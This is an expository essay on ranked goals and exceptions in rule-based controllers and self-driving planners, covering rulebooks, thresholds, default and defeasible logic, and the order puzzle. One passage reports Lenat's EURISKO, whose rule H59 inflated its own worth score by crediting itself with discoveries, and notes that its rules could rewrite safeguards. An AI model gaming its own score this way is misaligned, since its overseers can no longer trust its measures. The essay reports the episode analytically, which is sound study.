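| Clearance: keep away from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: do not cross the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path length: keep the path short | shortest | second | third | longest |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Clearance and lane keeping rank between them but are not ranked against each other. Path a is worse than all the others because it does worst on blockage. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and they tie on everything else. The ranking does not decide between b and c, because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and no higher goal separates them. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a strength, because a regulator can leave the choices it does not care about to each manufacturer.

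A developer who wants a single best path has to rank the two middle goals. With lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. With clearance above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a, because b loses to both c and d on clearance before lane keeping is considered. The team tried both rankings on the planner of its research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path stayed in the lane under the first ranking and crossed the boundary under the second.

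### Adding a fifth goal

Suppose the developers have put clearance above lane keeping, so that the order is c, d, b, a. They then learn of a pothole that only path c runs through, and they add a goal to avoid potholes. The result depends on where they put it:

| Position of the pothole goal | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below path length, at the bottom | c, d, b, a |
| Between path length and lane keeping | d, c, b, a |
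| Between lane keeping and clearance | d, c, b, a |
| Between clearance and blockage | d, b, c, a |
| Above blockage, at the top | d, b, a, c |

If the new goal is ranked last, it changes nothing, because the older goals already rank all four paths without ties. If it is ranked one place higher, above path length, c and d swap places, because path length was the only reason to prefer c to d. If it is also ranked above clearance, b moves ahead of c as well. If it is ranked first, the path that used to be best becomes the worst, behind one that leaves the car stuck.

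Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference, so that if x was strictly better than y before the change, it still is afterwards:

- ranking two goals that were unranked;
- merging two goals of equal rank by a formula that rises whenever either violation rises;
- adding a goal below all the others.

If a new goal is ranked below every old one, any outcome x that was strictly better than y remains so. Because x was strictly better, it does better than y on at least one old goal. If x does worse on another old goal, it already makes up for that on a higher old goal, and the addition doesn't change this. If x does worse on the new goal, it makes up for that on the old goal where it does better, which ranks higher. It follows that any outcome that is best after the addition was already among the best before it. The new goal can only separate outcomes that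 used to be exactly equal.

Only the bottom position guarantees that adding a new goal will not reverse the order of any two outcomes. If the new goal ranks above even one old goal, there can be two outcomes that differ only on those two goals, and the addition will reverse their order. The addition may still do no harm if no such outcomes ever occur, but the developers have to examine the possible outcomes to find that out. If they put the new goal at the bottom, they can rely on the proof instead.

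Adding the pothole goal unranked, so that someone can rank it later, also breaks preferences. Path c does worse on potholes than every other path, and no goal ranks above the pothole goal to make up for it, so c is no longer better than any other path. It isn't worse than any of them either, because it keeps its old advantages. The planner used to have one best path and now has two, c and d, and may take either. Leaving the new goal unranked against just one old goal can be enough to cause this.

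The lost preferences may later be reversed. If a colleague ranks the pothole goal above everything else, the order becomes d, b, a, c, which reverses the earlier preferences for c. Ranking the goal this way is a change of the first kind on the list, so the theorem applies, and the change overturns no strict preference that existed just before it. Adding the goal unranked had already removed the preferences for c, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one would not report a reversal at either step.

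### What the guarantee is worth

The lowest-ranked goal affects the choice only between outcomes that tie on every goal above it. The four paths all differ in length, and measured lengths almost never match exactly, so the pothole goal would almost never affect the choice if it were ranked below path length. That is the main reason it is harmless there.

Putting a new safety goal at the bottom of the ranking is no use. Suppose the pressure in the tank reaches 9 bar, the vapour is toxic, and a worker may be standing beside the vent. If the controller opens the vent at once, the tank will stay above 8 bar for 41 seconds and release 2 kg of vapour, and the worker will be exposed to it. If the controller instead sounds an alarm and waits 15 seconds for the worker to leave, the tank will stay above 8 bar for 56 seconds and release 3 kg. If the designers measure burst prevention by the time above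 8 bar, opening at once is better for both existing goals, preventing a burst and limiting the release of vapour. A new goal to protect the worker would therefore make the controller wait if it were ranked first, but would change nothing if it were ranked last.

Waiting reverses an earlier strict preference, as the designers intended. A new safety goal is meant to change some decisions, so a proof that every earlier preference survived would mean they had ranked the goal in the wrong place. A list of the preferences that the new goal reverses would help them more, because they could check whether they intended each reversal. Here the list would include one they did not expect. If the worker cannot leave, ranking the new goal first keeps the vent shut while pressure rises in the tank next to the worker.

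The guarantee is more useful when different people write different parts of the ranking. Censi and colleagues suggest that public debate and regulation should fix the important goals and priorities, especially those about safety and liability, and that each manufacturer should fill in the rest. A manufacturer that only adds goals at the bottom cannot reverse any of the regulator's strict preferences. But this scheme doesn't suit their own example of a regional addition, a goal about which side of the road to drive on. If the shared rulebook already contained a goal about comfort, a driving-side goal below it would matter only when choosing between equally comfortable paths. The shared rulebook would have to end before the first goal that a region might need to outrank.

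The order in which goals are written matters for the same reason. At the time of the paper, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 goals. The team estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 goals in about a dozen ordered groups. If the developers could write the other 185 in descending order of importance, each would go in at the bottom and the guarantee would cover all of them. In practice, people discover goals as problems turn up, and many of the new goals would have to go above existing ones.

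Splitting a goal in two is another natural extension that the guarantee does not cover. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. With a single collision goal, measured by speed at impact, the car planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The team then split the goal by fault, ranking collisions the car would cause above those someone else had caused. The car now planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming towards it on the wrong side of the road, even though the impact would be at a higher speed.

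### One ranking, several measures

A rulebook has to measure how badly each goal is violated as well as rank the goals, and a poor measure can undermine a sensible ranking. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. A first attempt might score 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car has to break the limit for the sake of a higher goal, this measure gives the same score to 46 km/h and 90 km/h. They recommend that designers think about what should happen when a goal has to give way, and suggest instead measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess over 45 km/h.

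These two measures can give opposite rankings. Two seconds at 90 km/h score 2 on the first measure and 90 on the second, while ten seconds at 50 km/h score 10 and 50. The short burst at twice the limit is therefore better than the longer, milder breach by the first measure and worse by the second. For collisions with people, the team suggests measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least slow down as much as it can.

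In the tank, an all-or-nothing measure is worse than uninformative. Leave the worker aside, and suppose that the pressure is 9 bar, the vapour is toxic, and the controller has three options for the next ten minutes:

| Option | Time above 8 bar | Vapour released |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the vent shut | 600 seconds | 0 kg |
| Short release: close the vent once the pressure is down | 41 seconds | 2 kg |
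| Long release: hold the vent open throughout | 40 seconds | 30 kg |

Burst prevention ranks above containment, as before. If the designers measure burst prevention by whether the pressure ever exceeds 8 bar, all three options score 1, because the pressure is already at 9. The system then chooses by containment and keeps the vent shut. If the designers measure the seconds above 8 bar instead, the system chooses the long release, and the tank gives off an extra 28 kg of toxic vapour to shorten that time by one second.

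The designers intended neither. The tank's two if-then rules produce the short release, because R2-tank closes the vent once a new reading shows 8 bar or less. If the designers checked the rules against either version of the ranking, they would conclude that the rules were wrong, when the measure is at fault.

The long release ranks first because exact ties are rare on any finely graded measure, so the lower goals almost never affect the choice. Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each goal a threshold and count only the violation beyond it. If the designers tolerate up to 60 seconds above 8 bar, both releases score 0 on burst prevention and the closed vent scores 540. The short release then ranks first because it does better on containment. The threshold also solves the problem of the worker at the vent. Waiting for the worker to leave takes 56 seconds, which is within the tolerance, so the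 designers can rank the worker's safety just below burst prevention instead of at the top, and the vent will still open if the worker cannot leave.

Thresholds need care in a system that people keep extending. Changing a threshold is not one of the three safe changes, and introducing the 60-second tolerance reversed the order of the two releases although the ranking of goals stayed the same. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if some option stays within every threshold, the best options are exactly those that do. The rulebook treats them all as equal, so designers who want a single answer need at least one low-ranked goal without a threshold. But because thresholds create more ties, a new goal at the bottom of the ranking can affect more choices.

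Wongpiromsarn's main example shows how much can depend on these choices. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. It can hold its speed, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or hold its speed and move over by a metre. The chance that a pedestrian will step out is 0.1% if the car holds its speed, whether or not it moves over. The chance rises to 1% if the car slows gently, because some people will think it is giving way, and to 2% if it brakes hard, although it then stops in time. Avoiding a collision ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them.

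Each of the four options can be best under this one ranking. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of collision, holding speed is best. If they accept no chance of collision, braking to a stop is best, unless they also tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane, which makes moving over best. Gentle slowing is best if they judge collisions by the worst case and set the threshold between the impact of a gently slowed car and that of one at full speed, even though slowing makes a collision ten times as likely as holding speed does. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for everyone. It also follows that someone maintaining such a system can tell little about its behaviour from an ordered list of goals unless the list includes the measures and thresholds.

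A tolerance can also be used to speed up a search, a purpose that is easy to confuse with this one. The number of best paths under a rulebook can grow exponentially with the size of the road network. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore accepts a small set of approximate answers, and reports running times over a hundred times shorter than those of existing methods. Under its definition, one option may stand in for another if, for every goal on which it is worse by more than the tolerance, it is not much worse on some higher goal, even if it is not better there.

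Applied to the tank with a tolerance of 5%, this definition would let an option with 41 seconds above 8 bar and 500 kg of vapour replace the long release, which has 40 seconds and 30 kg. Because the two options nearly tie on burst prevention, the definition sets no limit on the vapour. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that it does not require the answers to be near-optimal, since their aim was a fast search that returns a small set. Designers who want lower-ranked goals to count should therefore put the tolerance into the measures, as Wongpiromsarn does, rather than rely on a tolerance in the search.

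Some recent work applies these ideas to ranked principles for language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that system-level moral principles should take lexicographic priority over users' instructions, but concedes that this is much harder when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. *SPA* (2025) treats training a model to be harmless first and helpful second as a lexicographic problem, though its method only approximates a solution. Anthropic lists four properties for its Claude models, from "broadly safe" down to "genuinely helpful", and wants Claude to generally prioritise them in that order when they conflict. The full text adds that the order is not strict and that the lower properties are more than tie-breakers. A non-strict order avoids the problem of rare ties, but it brings back the weighing that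 a strict ranking makes unnecessary, and the theorem about adding goals at the bottom no longer applies.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

A goal that is missing from the ranking doesn't count even as a tie-breaker. None of the four goals in the overtaking example covers oncoming traffic. Paths c and d both cross the lane boundary, and with clearance ranked above lane keeping, c is the best path whether or not a lorry is coming the other way. Censi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle, and note that this choice is right only if there is nobody outside the picture for the car to hit.

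Wongpiromsarn mentions a case from Romania in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car. This case inspired the pedestrian example, whose four goals cover collisions with pedestrians but not with other vehicles. Only the lane-keeping goal counts against moving over, and it is scored by the deviation in metres, so the same swerve gets the same score on an empty road as on a busy one. Omissions like this are hard to notice because a ranking gives an equally definite answer without the missing goal.

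Games make it easy to see how far written rules can drift from what their writers intended. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program of the same name that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of a science-fiction war game with over a hundred pages of rules. Under one of these rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

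EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, for instance by banning repairs to damaged ships. According to Lenat, the new rules opened different loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. He gave the program only 40% of the credit for the first win and took the rest himself, because he had gone through its results every morning and thrown out the rules of thumb he thought were bad.

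### A rule that raised its own score

EURISKO also ranked its own rules. Each had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000, which was supposed to reflect how useful the rule had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred rules with higher scores. One of the first rules it invented, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

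The score measured recorded credit instead of usefulness, and H59 could write to the record. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because EURISKO's rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rules could not modify. EURISKO also invented a rule to delete all machine-made rules on the grounds that they were terrible. That rule was one of the first it chose to delete, which ended the problem.

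Lenat tells each of these anecdotes in one paragraph, from memory of his own program, and prints no record of the runs. But the weakness behind the first doesn't depend on the details. Ordinary rule engines don't invent rules, but they can have the same weakness if a designer stores a goal's priority as a fact in working memory so that the system can adjust it to circumstances. Any rule that writes to that fact can then change the ranking, including one that a later author adds for an unrelated reason. It is safer to keep the ranking where no rule can write to it.

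### When no single order fits

Designers have good reason to want an adjustable ranking, because people do not seem to rank goals the same way in every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared rulebooks with human judgements in 92 driving scenarios. Each scenario had several feasible paths, and people had said which of two they preferred. Rulebooks made for a particular scenario matched these judgements more often than a single rulebook used for all the scenarios.

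That result was partly expected, since a ranking adjusted to each scenario can match the answers more easily. But in one scenario the disagreement had a clear cause. Pedestrians had come too close to the car, and the default ranking favoured a sharp move away from them to gain clearance. Most people preferred the car to keep its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre would be harder for others to interpret. The ranking that matched their answers put ease of interpretation above extra clearance.

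No position for the goal in a single fixed ranking suits both the general case and this one. The ranking would need a condition, so that clearance normally comes first but ranks lower when pedestrians have caused the close approach. In a rule-based system, the natural way to write this is as an exception, a narrower rule whose conclusion overrides the general rule's.

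## Adding an exception that must override existing rules

R1, the program that configured VAX computers for DEC, could turn a bare order into a working system, but it originally could not adapt that system to one customer's plans. McDermott and Steele (1981), in *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints*, explain how they added this ability. A second program, XSEL, would help a salesperson choose the main components, then pass the order to R1 along with any special requirements. Those requirements had to override R1's ordinary rules, and when an order had none, R1 had to work as before. Because a customer's needs could affect almost any part of a configuration, the team considered redesigning R1, but they found that adding a fairly small number of rules was enough.

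### Commands stored as facts

XSEL can issue 20 different commands. Most specify where a component should go or what it should connect to, and the rest tighten or relax a restriction R1 normally applies. R1 stores each command in working memory as an ordinary fact, and the new rules test for these facts.

One command gives the exact place of a module on the Unibus, one of the VAX's data channels. Modules plug into boards called backplanes, which sit in boxes. Rules that respond to this command fire at several points in the normal process:

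1. Before R1 works out the best sequence for the modules, it sets aside every module whose place a command has fixed.
2. When R1 chooses the next module for a box, a module that a command assigns to the next backplane position goes ahead of the next one in the sequence.
3. When R1 selects the backplane, it makes sure that the type and size suit that module.
4. As R1 fills the backplane, it places any other modules that commands assign there, and only then adds modules from the sequence.

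Between these points the ordinary rules do the work. If there is no command, the new rules never match.

R1 now had 760 rules, not counting those for floor layout, and 87 of them responded to commands. The team also edited about 20 old rules, adding a condition to each so that it applied in fewer situations and a new rule could fire.

The extension needed so few edits because the team had always written R1's rules so that each rule's conditions include everything that must hold for its action to be safe. It therefore doesn't matter how the current situation came about. If a command has put a module in an unusual slot, the ordinary rules apply just as they would if one of them had put it there. This would not have worked in a rule set full of implicit context, the unstated reliance on earlier rules that Davis and King describe.

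The team then realised that R1 could issue commands to itself. R1 checks the combined data rate of certain modules long before it places them. If the total is too high for one Unibus and the machine has several, R1 can store a command that assigns each module to a particular Unibus and carry it out later.

McDermott and Steele's paper is good evidence that a large group of exceptions can require few edits to old rules. It is weaker evidence that the new rules never interfered with an ordinary order, because they counted rules rather than errors and XSEL was still under development when they wrote.

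The same method did not suit floor layout, the task of arranging the equipment in the customer's rooms. Elsewhere in the configuration, R1's ordinary rules gave acceptable results, and the commands only had to override them occasionally. But a good room layout requires information from the customer, and most customers wanted a say in where things went. R1 also had little knowledge of the task. It put terminals and printers near the busiest door and everything else far from it, and if a group of components didn't fit, it removed the previous group and tried again. The team therefore reversed the order for floor layout, so that the customer's wishes came first and R1's ordinary rules filled in whatever the customer had left open.

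### Three ways to write an exception

The tank now needs an exception too. When a sensor detects a worker beside the vent, an alarm sounds, and for the next 15 seconds the program that feeds the engine adds the fact "worker leaving" to the readings. The designers want the vent to stay closed during that time:

- R3-tank: if the pressure is above 8 bar, a worker is leaving and there is no vent command yet, set the vent command to closed.

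R3-tank has to override R1-tank, which opens the vent above 8 bar. The designers could narrow R1-tank by adding the condition "and no worker is leaving", as the R1 team did with about 20 of their rules. The two rules would then never match at the same time, so their order wouldn't matter, but somebody has to find R1-tank and edit it.

The designers could instead leave R1-tank unchanged and rely on specificity, since R3-tank has one more condition. But CLIPS compares salience before anything else, so R3-tank would need the same salience as R1-tank, 30. They would also have to select the complexity strategy, which could change the order in which any other rules of equal salience fire.

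Finally, they could declare that R3-tank defeats R1-tank. Both rules stay as they are, and the declaration is a separate line that the next author can read. The meaning of such a declaration is less obvious than it looks, and logicians have worked out in detail what it might be.

### Default logic with priorities

Raymond Reiter introduced default logic in 1980 to describe reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Delgrande and Schaub define a default rule by three parts: a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The rule allows the conclusion if the prerequisite is established and nothing contradicts the justification. In a normal default, the justification is the same as the conclusion. Written as a normal default, R1-tank would become "if the pressure is above 8 bar, and opening the vent is consistent with everything else we conclude, open the vent."

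A default theory consists of a set D of defaults and a set W of known facts. A possible overall result is, confusingly for this subject, called an extension; "result set" will do here. To test whether a set E is one, start with E₀ = W. At each step, form the next set, Eᵢ₊₁, by adding to Eᵢ:

- everything that follows from Eᵢ by ordinary logic;
- the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose justification E does not contradict.

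E is a result set if it equals the union of all these steps. The test refers to E from the beginning, so it can only confirm or reject a guess at E.

At 9 bar with toxic vapour and no worker nearby, the tank's defaults give two result sets. In one, the vent is open, which blocks the default for closing it. In the other, the vent is closed, which blocks the default for opening it. An ordered default theory adds a priority relation between defaults, written <, to choose between the result sets. The relation is a strict partial order, so it may leave some pairs unranked, as the priority relation in a rulebook may, but it can never rank two defaults equal. If the default for opening ranks above the default for closing, the vent opens.

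Everyone agrees on cases like this, where both defaults apply from the start, but not on cases where applying one default establishes the prerequisite of another.

### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed from the 1980s onwards, declares priorities between individual rules in a superiority relation, a list of which rules override which. It has facts, strict rules that allow no exceptions, defeasible rules that other rules can override, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.

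In the standard version, a conclusion follows defeasibly if facts and strict rules prove it. Otherwise it follows only if all of these hold:

- facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite;
- some strict or defeasible rule supports the conclusion, and all that rule's conditions follow;
- every rule for the opposite either has a condition that demonstrably fails to follow, or loses to a superior rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions all follow.

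Suppose the tank is at 9 bar with toxic vapour and a worker leaving, and its three rules are defeasible and written without the checks for an existing vent command. The designers have declared that R1-tank beats R2-tank and that R3-tank beats R1-tank. The logic cannot conclude that the vent should open, because no rule beats R3-tank. It concludes that the vent should be closed, because R3-tank beats R1-tank, the only rule for opening it. After 15 seconds, R3-tank's condition no longer holds, and the vent opens.

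If the designers had forgotten to rank R3-tank against R1-tank, neither conclusion would follow and the controller would issue no command. Default logic would instead produce two result sets, one with the vent open and one with it closed. With the tank at 9 bar, issuing no command is little safer than picking one of the two results, but it is easier to spot in a test.

Some exceptions cancel a rule without supporting the opposite conclusion. If the pressure gauge is faulty, the designers may want to ignore R1-tank without concluding that the vent should be closed. Philosophers call this undercutting. John Horty's *Defaults with priorities* (2007) describes it but leaves it as an open problem, because none of the paper's constructions handled it. A priority only settles a conflict between rules, and here the rules don't conflict. A defeater in Nute's logic can block the conclusion that the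 vent should open, but it attacks that conclusion whichever rule supports it, so a faulty gauge could also block a rule that opens the vent because of a fire. The designers can instead add the condition "and the gauge is not known to be faulty" to R1-tank, which affects only that rule.

### The order puzzle

A short puzzle shows how much can depend on the reading of a priority. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, work through it with three officers who give orders to a Corporal O'Reilly. A higher number means a higher rank:

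- Captain (1): in winter, turn the heat on.
- Major (2): in winter, do not open the window.
- Colonel (3): if the heat is on, open the window.

The puzzle is set in winter. As in the earlier example of the pump and its power supply, the most important rule applies only after the least important one has taken effect. Liao and colleagues define three procedures for working out what O'Reilly should do.

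The **greedy** procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranked order that is in force and doesn't contradict any order already applied. At the start, only the Captain's and Major's orders are in force. The Major outranks the Captain, so O'Reilly follows the Major's order first and keeps the window closed, then follows the Captain's and turns the heat on. This brings the Colonel's order into force, but it contradicts the Major's order to keep the window closed, so O'Reilly doesn't carry it out. The heat ends up on and the window closed.

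**Reduction** starts with a guess at the result. We take every order that would be in force if the guess were right, drop its condition, and apply these orders from the highest rank down. We accept the guess if the same result comes out. If we guess that the heat is on and the window is open, all three orders are in force. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's contradicts it and drops out, and the Captain's turns the heat on, which confirms the guess. If we guess that the heat is on and the window is closed, the same three orders are in force and again open the window, so the guess fails. All other guesses fail too.

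Under **optimization**, we go through the orders from the highest rank down and keep each one that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. The Colonel's order stays, because it requires nothing while the heat is off. The Major's order to keep the window closed also stays. We drop the Captain's order to turn on the heat, because obeying it would force O'Reilly to break one of the other two. O'Reilly must therefore keep the window closed but has no order to turn on the heat.

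Optimization does not go as far as ordering the heat off. Hansen (2007) explains in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* why conditional orders should not be read backwards in this way. "If the police stop you, show your driving licence" does not mean that a person without a licence must avoid being stopped.

The three procedures also differ in what happens when somebody adds a rule. Without the Captain's order, all three keep the window closed and the heat isn't mentioned. Adding it at the lowest rank has these effects:

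| Procedure | Heat | Window | Effect of adding the Captain's order | Order not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | closed | turns the heat on | Colonel's |
| Reduction | on | open | turns the heat on and opens the window | Major's |
| Optimization | no order | closed | none | Captain's |

A new goal at the bottom of a ranking never reverses a strict preference, but under Reduction a new conditional rule at the bottom can reverse an earlier conclusion. In O'Reilly's case, the lowest-ranked order reverses what he does with the window. Under Optimization, a new lowest-ranked order can't change which of the older orders O'Reilly keeps, because he considers it last. Greedy also preserves all earlier conclusions in this case, but it can bring a higher-ranked order into force and then leave that order unfulfilled.

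### What an ordinary rule engine concludes

A forward-chaining engine can give either of the first two answers, depending on whether the window rules check for an existing window command. Suppose each order becomes a rule whose salience is its rank. With the check, the Major's rule fires first and closes the window, the Captain's rule turns on the heat, and the Colonel's rule doesn't match because a window command already exists, which gives the Greedy answer. Without the check, the Colonel's rule fires last and overwrites the Major's command, so the window ends up open, as under Reduction.

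That agreement with Reduction is a coincidence of this example. In the original tank rules, the lower-priority rule wrote last, and the vent closed at 9 bar. The check that fixed the tank also commits its designers to something like Greedy, which is harmless as long as no vent rule depends on another rule's result.

An engine that goes through its rules only once, as Drools does in sequential mode, can also miss a high-ranking rule whose condition is met only later in the pass. Hansen gives an example with three instructions, from highest to lowest rank: your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your job requires you to go out, and your friends want you not to wear a scarf. A single pass checks the doctor's instruction before your job has required you to go out and never returns to it, so you go out without a scarf. A procedure that starts again from the top after each step applies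 the doctor's instruction once you have to go out, so you wear the scarf.

### Who defends which answer

Hansen traces the procedure that Liao and colleagues call Greedy to work on default logic by Marek and Truszczyński, and later by Brewka. He objects to it with a version of the party puzzle. Your mother, whose word counts most, says that if you drink you must not drive. Your best friend, who comes next, says that if you go to the party you must do the driving. An acquaintance, who matters least, says that if you go you should have a drink. Under Greedy, you drink and drive. Under Reduction, you drink and don't drive, which goes against your friend's instruction. Hansen thinks it clear that you should drive and refuse the drink, which is the result under Optimization.

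Brewka and Eiter proposed the guess-and-check method behind Reduction, and Horty defended its answer to the order puzzle. According to Hansen, Horty argued that O'Reilly faces a court-martial if he disobeys an order, unless obeying it would mean disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns on the heat and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the Major, and he can cite the Colonel's order as his excuse.

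Hansen accepts the principle but thinks Horty applies it to the wrong moment. Before O'Reilly touches the heat, he can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. He gains an excuse for disobeying the Major by carrying out the Captain's order, the least important of the three. Hansen compares this with a factory where the director has posted an order to press a red button if a light flashes. The foreman tells a trainee never to press it, and a colleague suggests making the light flash for fun. Once the light flashes, the director's order overrides the foreman's. But the trainee has no duty to make it flash unless the instruction to do so ranks at least as high as the foreman's.

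Hansen's case is strongest where an action is optional and would itself create the conflict. If somebody else has already turned on the heat, all three procedures have O'Reilly open the window, because the Colonel's order is in force from the start. People who write rules for a controller can use this distinction. The controller doesn't choose the pressure in the tank, so a rule about high pressure has to take effect whenever the pressure is high. But if a low-ranked rule would start a pump that could raise the pressure until a safety rule has to release toxic vapour, it is reasonable to ask whether the pump should start at all.

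The same structure appears in reasoning about facts. You know from physics that lightning will not strike a person inside a car. A coroner says that a man was struck by lightning, and a neighbour, your least reliable source, says he was drinking and driving. Hansen resolves the conflict by doubting the neighbour.

Reduction has two further drawbacks for a growing rule set, which are that it can give more than one answer or none at all. Liao and colleagues give an example of the first problem, equivalent to these four rules, from lowest to highest rank: if A then B; if A then not B; if B then C; if C then B. Given A, Reduction accepts "not B", but it also accepts "B and C", because once someone guesses both, the two highest-ranked rules support each other. For the second problem, suppose a doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, friends of lower rank tell you to go out without one,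 and an aunt, ranked lowest, asks you for a letter. Hansen shows that the Brewka and Eiter method finds no acceptable guess here, so the conflict over the scarf also prevents it from telling you to write to your aunt, although her request is unrelated.

Optimization also has a drawback. The Captain's and Major's orders both apply throughout the winter, so the Captain's order will take effect only if somebody has already turned on the heat, and the Captain might reasonably want to be told that.

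Hansen also lists examples in which his method misses an expected conclusion when the orders have no ranking. In one, the orders are not to kill, not to offer cigarettes, and to offer a cigarette if you do kill. Most people would say that, if you kill, the third order overrides the second because it is an exception to the ban on cigarettes. Hansen's method leaves the conflict unresolved. It doesn't give an order priority for having a narrower condition, so somebody has to rank the exception higher.

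Liao and colleagues show that, when every order has a different rank, Greedy and Reduction correspond to different ways of comparing chains of reasoning. The chain for opening the window uses the Captain's order (rank 1) and then the Colonel's (rank 3), and the chain for keeping it closed uses only the Major's (rank 2). Greedy corresponds to comparing the weakest link in each chain, so 2 beats 1 and the window stays closed. Reduction corresponds to comparing the last links, so 3 beats 2 and the window opens. The window also opens under the definition of defeasible logic above, because only the two rules that directly disagree are compared. To obtain Optimization, Liao and colleagues must also reject every chain containing an order O'Reilly has dropped. They do not argue for one procedure over the others.

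Delgrande and Schaub fault the ranking itself in cases like the pump example. Their own method finds no acceptable result for that example, and the way they turn priorities into conditions shows why.

### Turning a priority into conditions

A priority can always be written into the rules. The simplest scheme, from Zhou's *Structured Production System* (2017), gives the lower-ranked rule the extra condition that the higher-ranked rule is not applicable. For each condition of the higher-ranked rule, Zhou adds a rule that marks the higher-ranked rule as "not applicable" when that condition fails. For the tank, R2-tank would become "if the vapour is toxic and R1-tank is not applicable, close the vent". The added condition amounts to requiring that the pressure is not above 8 bar.

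The published scheme has rules that set the marker to "not applicable" but none that clear it. At 7 bar the marker would correctly let R2-tank close the vent. If the pressure then rose to 9 bar, the marker would remain and R2-tank could still fire. An engine whose facts change needs a rule that clears the marker, or must recompute it from each new set of readings.

Delgrande and Schaub's translation also controls the order in which defaults apply. Each default gets a name, and a default may not be considered until it has the mark "ok". After that, one of three new defaults can record what happens to it:

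- If its prerequisite is established and its justification is consistent with the result, it applies, and the system marks it "applied".
- If the negation of its prerequisite is consistent with the result, the system marks it "blocked".
- If the result contradicts its justification, the system also marks it "blocked".

A lower-ranked default gets its "ok" only when every higher-ranked default is marked "applied" or "blocked". The result is an ordinary default theory with no separate priority relation, so existing programs for default logic can run it. Priorities therefore add nothing to what default logic can express, although they may save a lot of writing.

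This translation gives no result for the order puzzle. If the final result includes the heat being on, the Colonel's order can't count as blocked for lack of heat. It can't apply yet either, because only the Captain's order turns on the heat, and that order has to wait until the Colonel's has been settled. So the heat never comes on, which contradicts the assumption. If the final result doesn't include the heat being on, the Colonel's order is blocked, the Major's closes the window, and the Captain's turns on the heat, which is again a contradiction. This failure can be useful to someone maintaining a rule set, since it exposes a ranking that Greedy would have followed without any warning.

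### Why later exceptions mean editing old rules

When developers write priorities into conditions by hand, they have to revisit rules that already worked each time they add an exception. Suppose the tank's designers replace all its priorities with conditions and then add a rule to open the vent whenever there is a fire nearby. The new rule conflicts with R2-tank and R3-tank, the two rules that close the vent, so both now need the condition "and there is no fire". The designers will have to compare the next rule for closing the vent with both rules for opening it. With ten rules for opening the vent and ten for closing it, there are 100 pairs, and every pair that can match at the same time needs a condition in one of its rules.

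Exceptions can also multiply the number of rules. If an exception applies when three conditions are all true, the old rule must apply only when at least one of them is false. In a rule language without "or", this requires three copies of the old rule, and three such exceptions to the same rule require 27.

*On Establishing Robust Consistency in Answer Set Programs* (Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner, 2022) presents a method meant to make this editing manageable for medical rule sets, which may change every month. Answer set programs are sets of logical rules that a solver uses to find consistent results. Two rules conflict if they have opposite conclusions and some patient could satisfy the conditions of both. The method computes the conditions that would remove all of one rule's conflicts at once, using only facts that the conflicting rules already mention, and a doctor chooses among them. Once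 the doctor has dealt with every conflicting rule, no permitted patient data can make the program contradict itself.

A program can find these edits but cannot determine which one is right. It could remove the contradiction between R1-tank and R2-tank by adding either "the pressure is not above 8 bar" to R2-tank or "the vapour is not toxic" to R1-tank, but the second edit keeps the vent shut at 9 bar. This is why Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner reject earlier methods that update the rules without asking the expert to approve each change.

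The wording of the new condition also matters, because answer set programs distinguish between "there is no information that a worker is leaving" and "it is known that no worker is leaving". Either condition would prevent R1-tank and R3-tank from applying at the same time. But if the sensor fails and reports nothing, R1-tank opens the vent under the first wording and leaves it shut under the second.

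Developers can avoid much of the repeated editing by changing each general rule once. R1-tank could get the condition "and nothing has suspended R1-tank", and every later exception could add a fact that suspends it. Delgrande and Schaub's "ok" marks work on a similar principle. An exception for the faulty gauge becomes easy to write, since it can suspend R1-tank without closing the vent. The exceptions must fire before the general rule, so they need a higher salience or an earlier phase, and the system must remove each suspension when the reason for it no longer holds. Two exceptions that conflict still need a priority between them.

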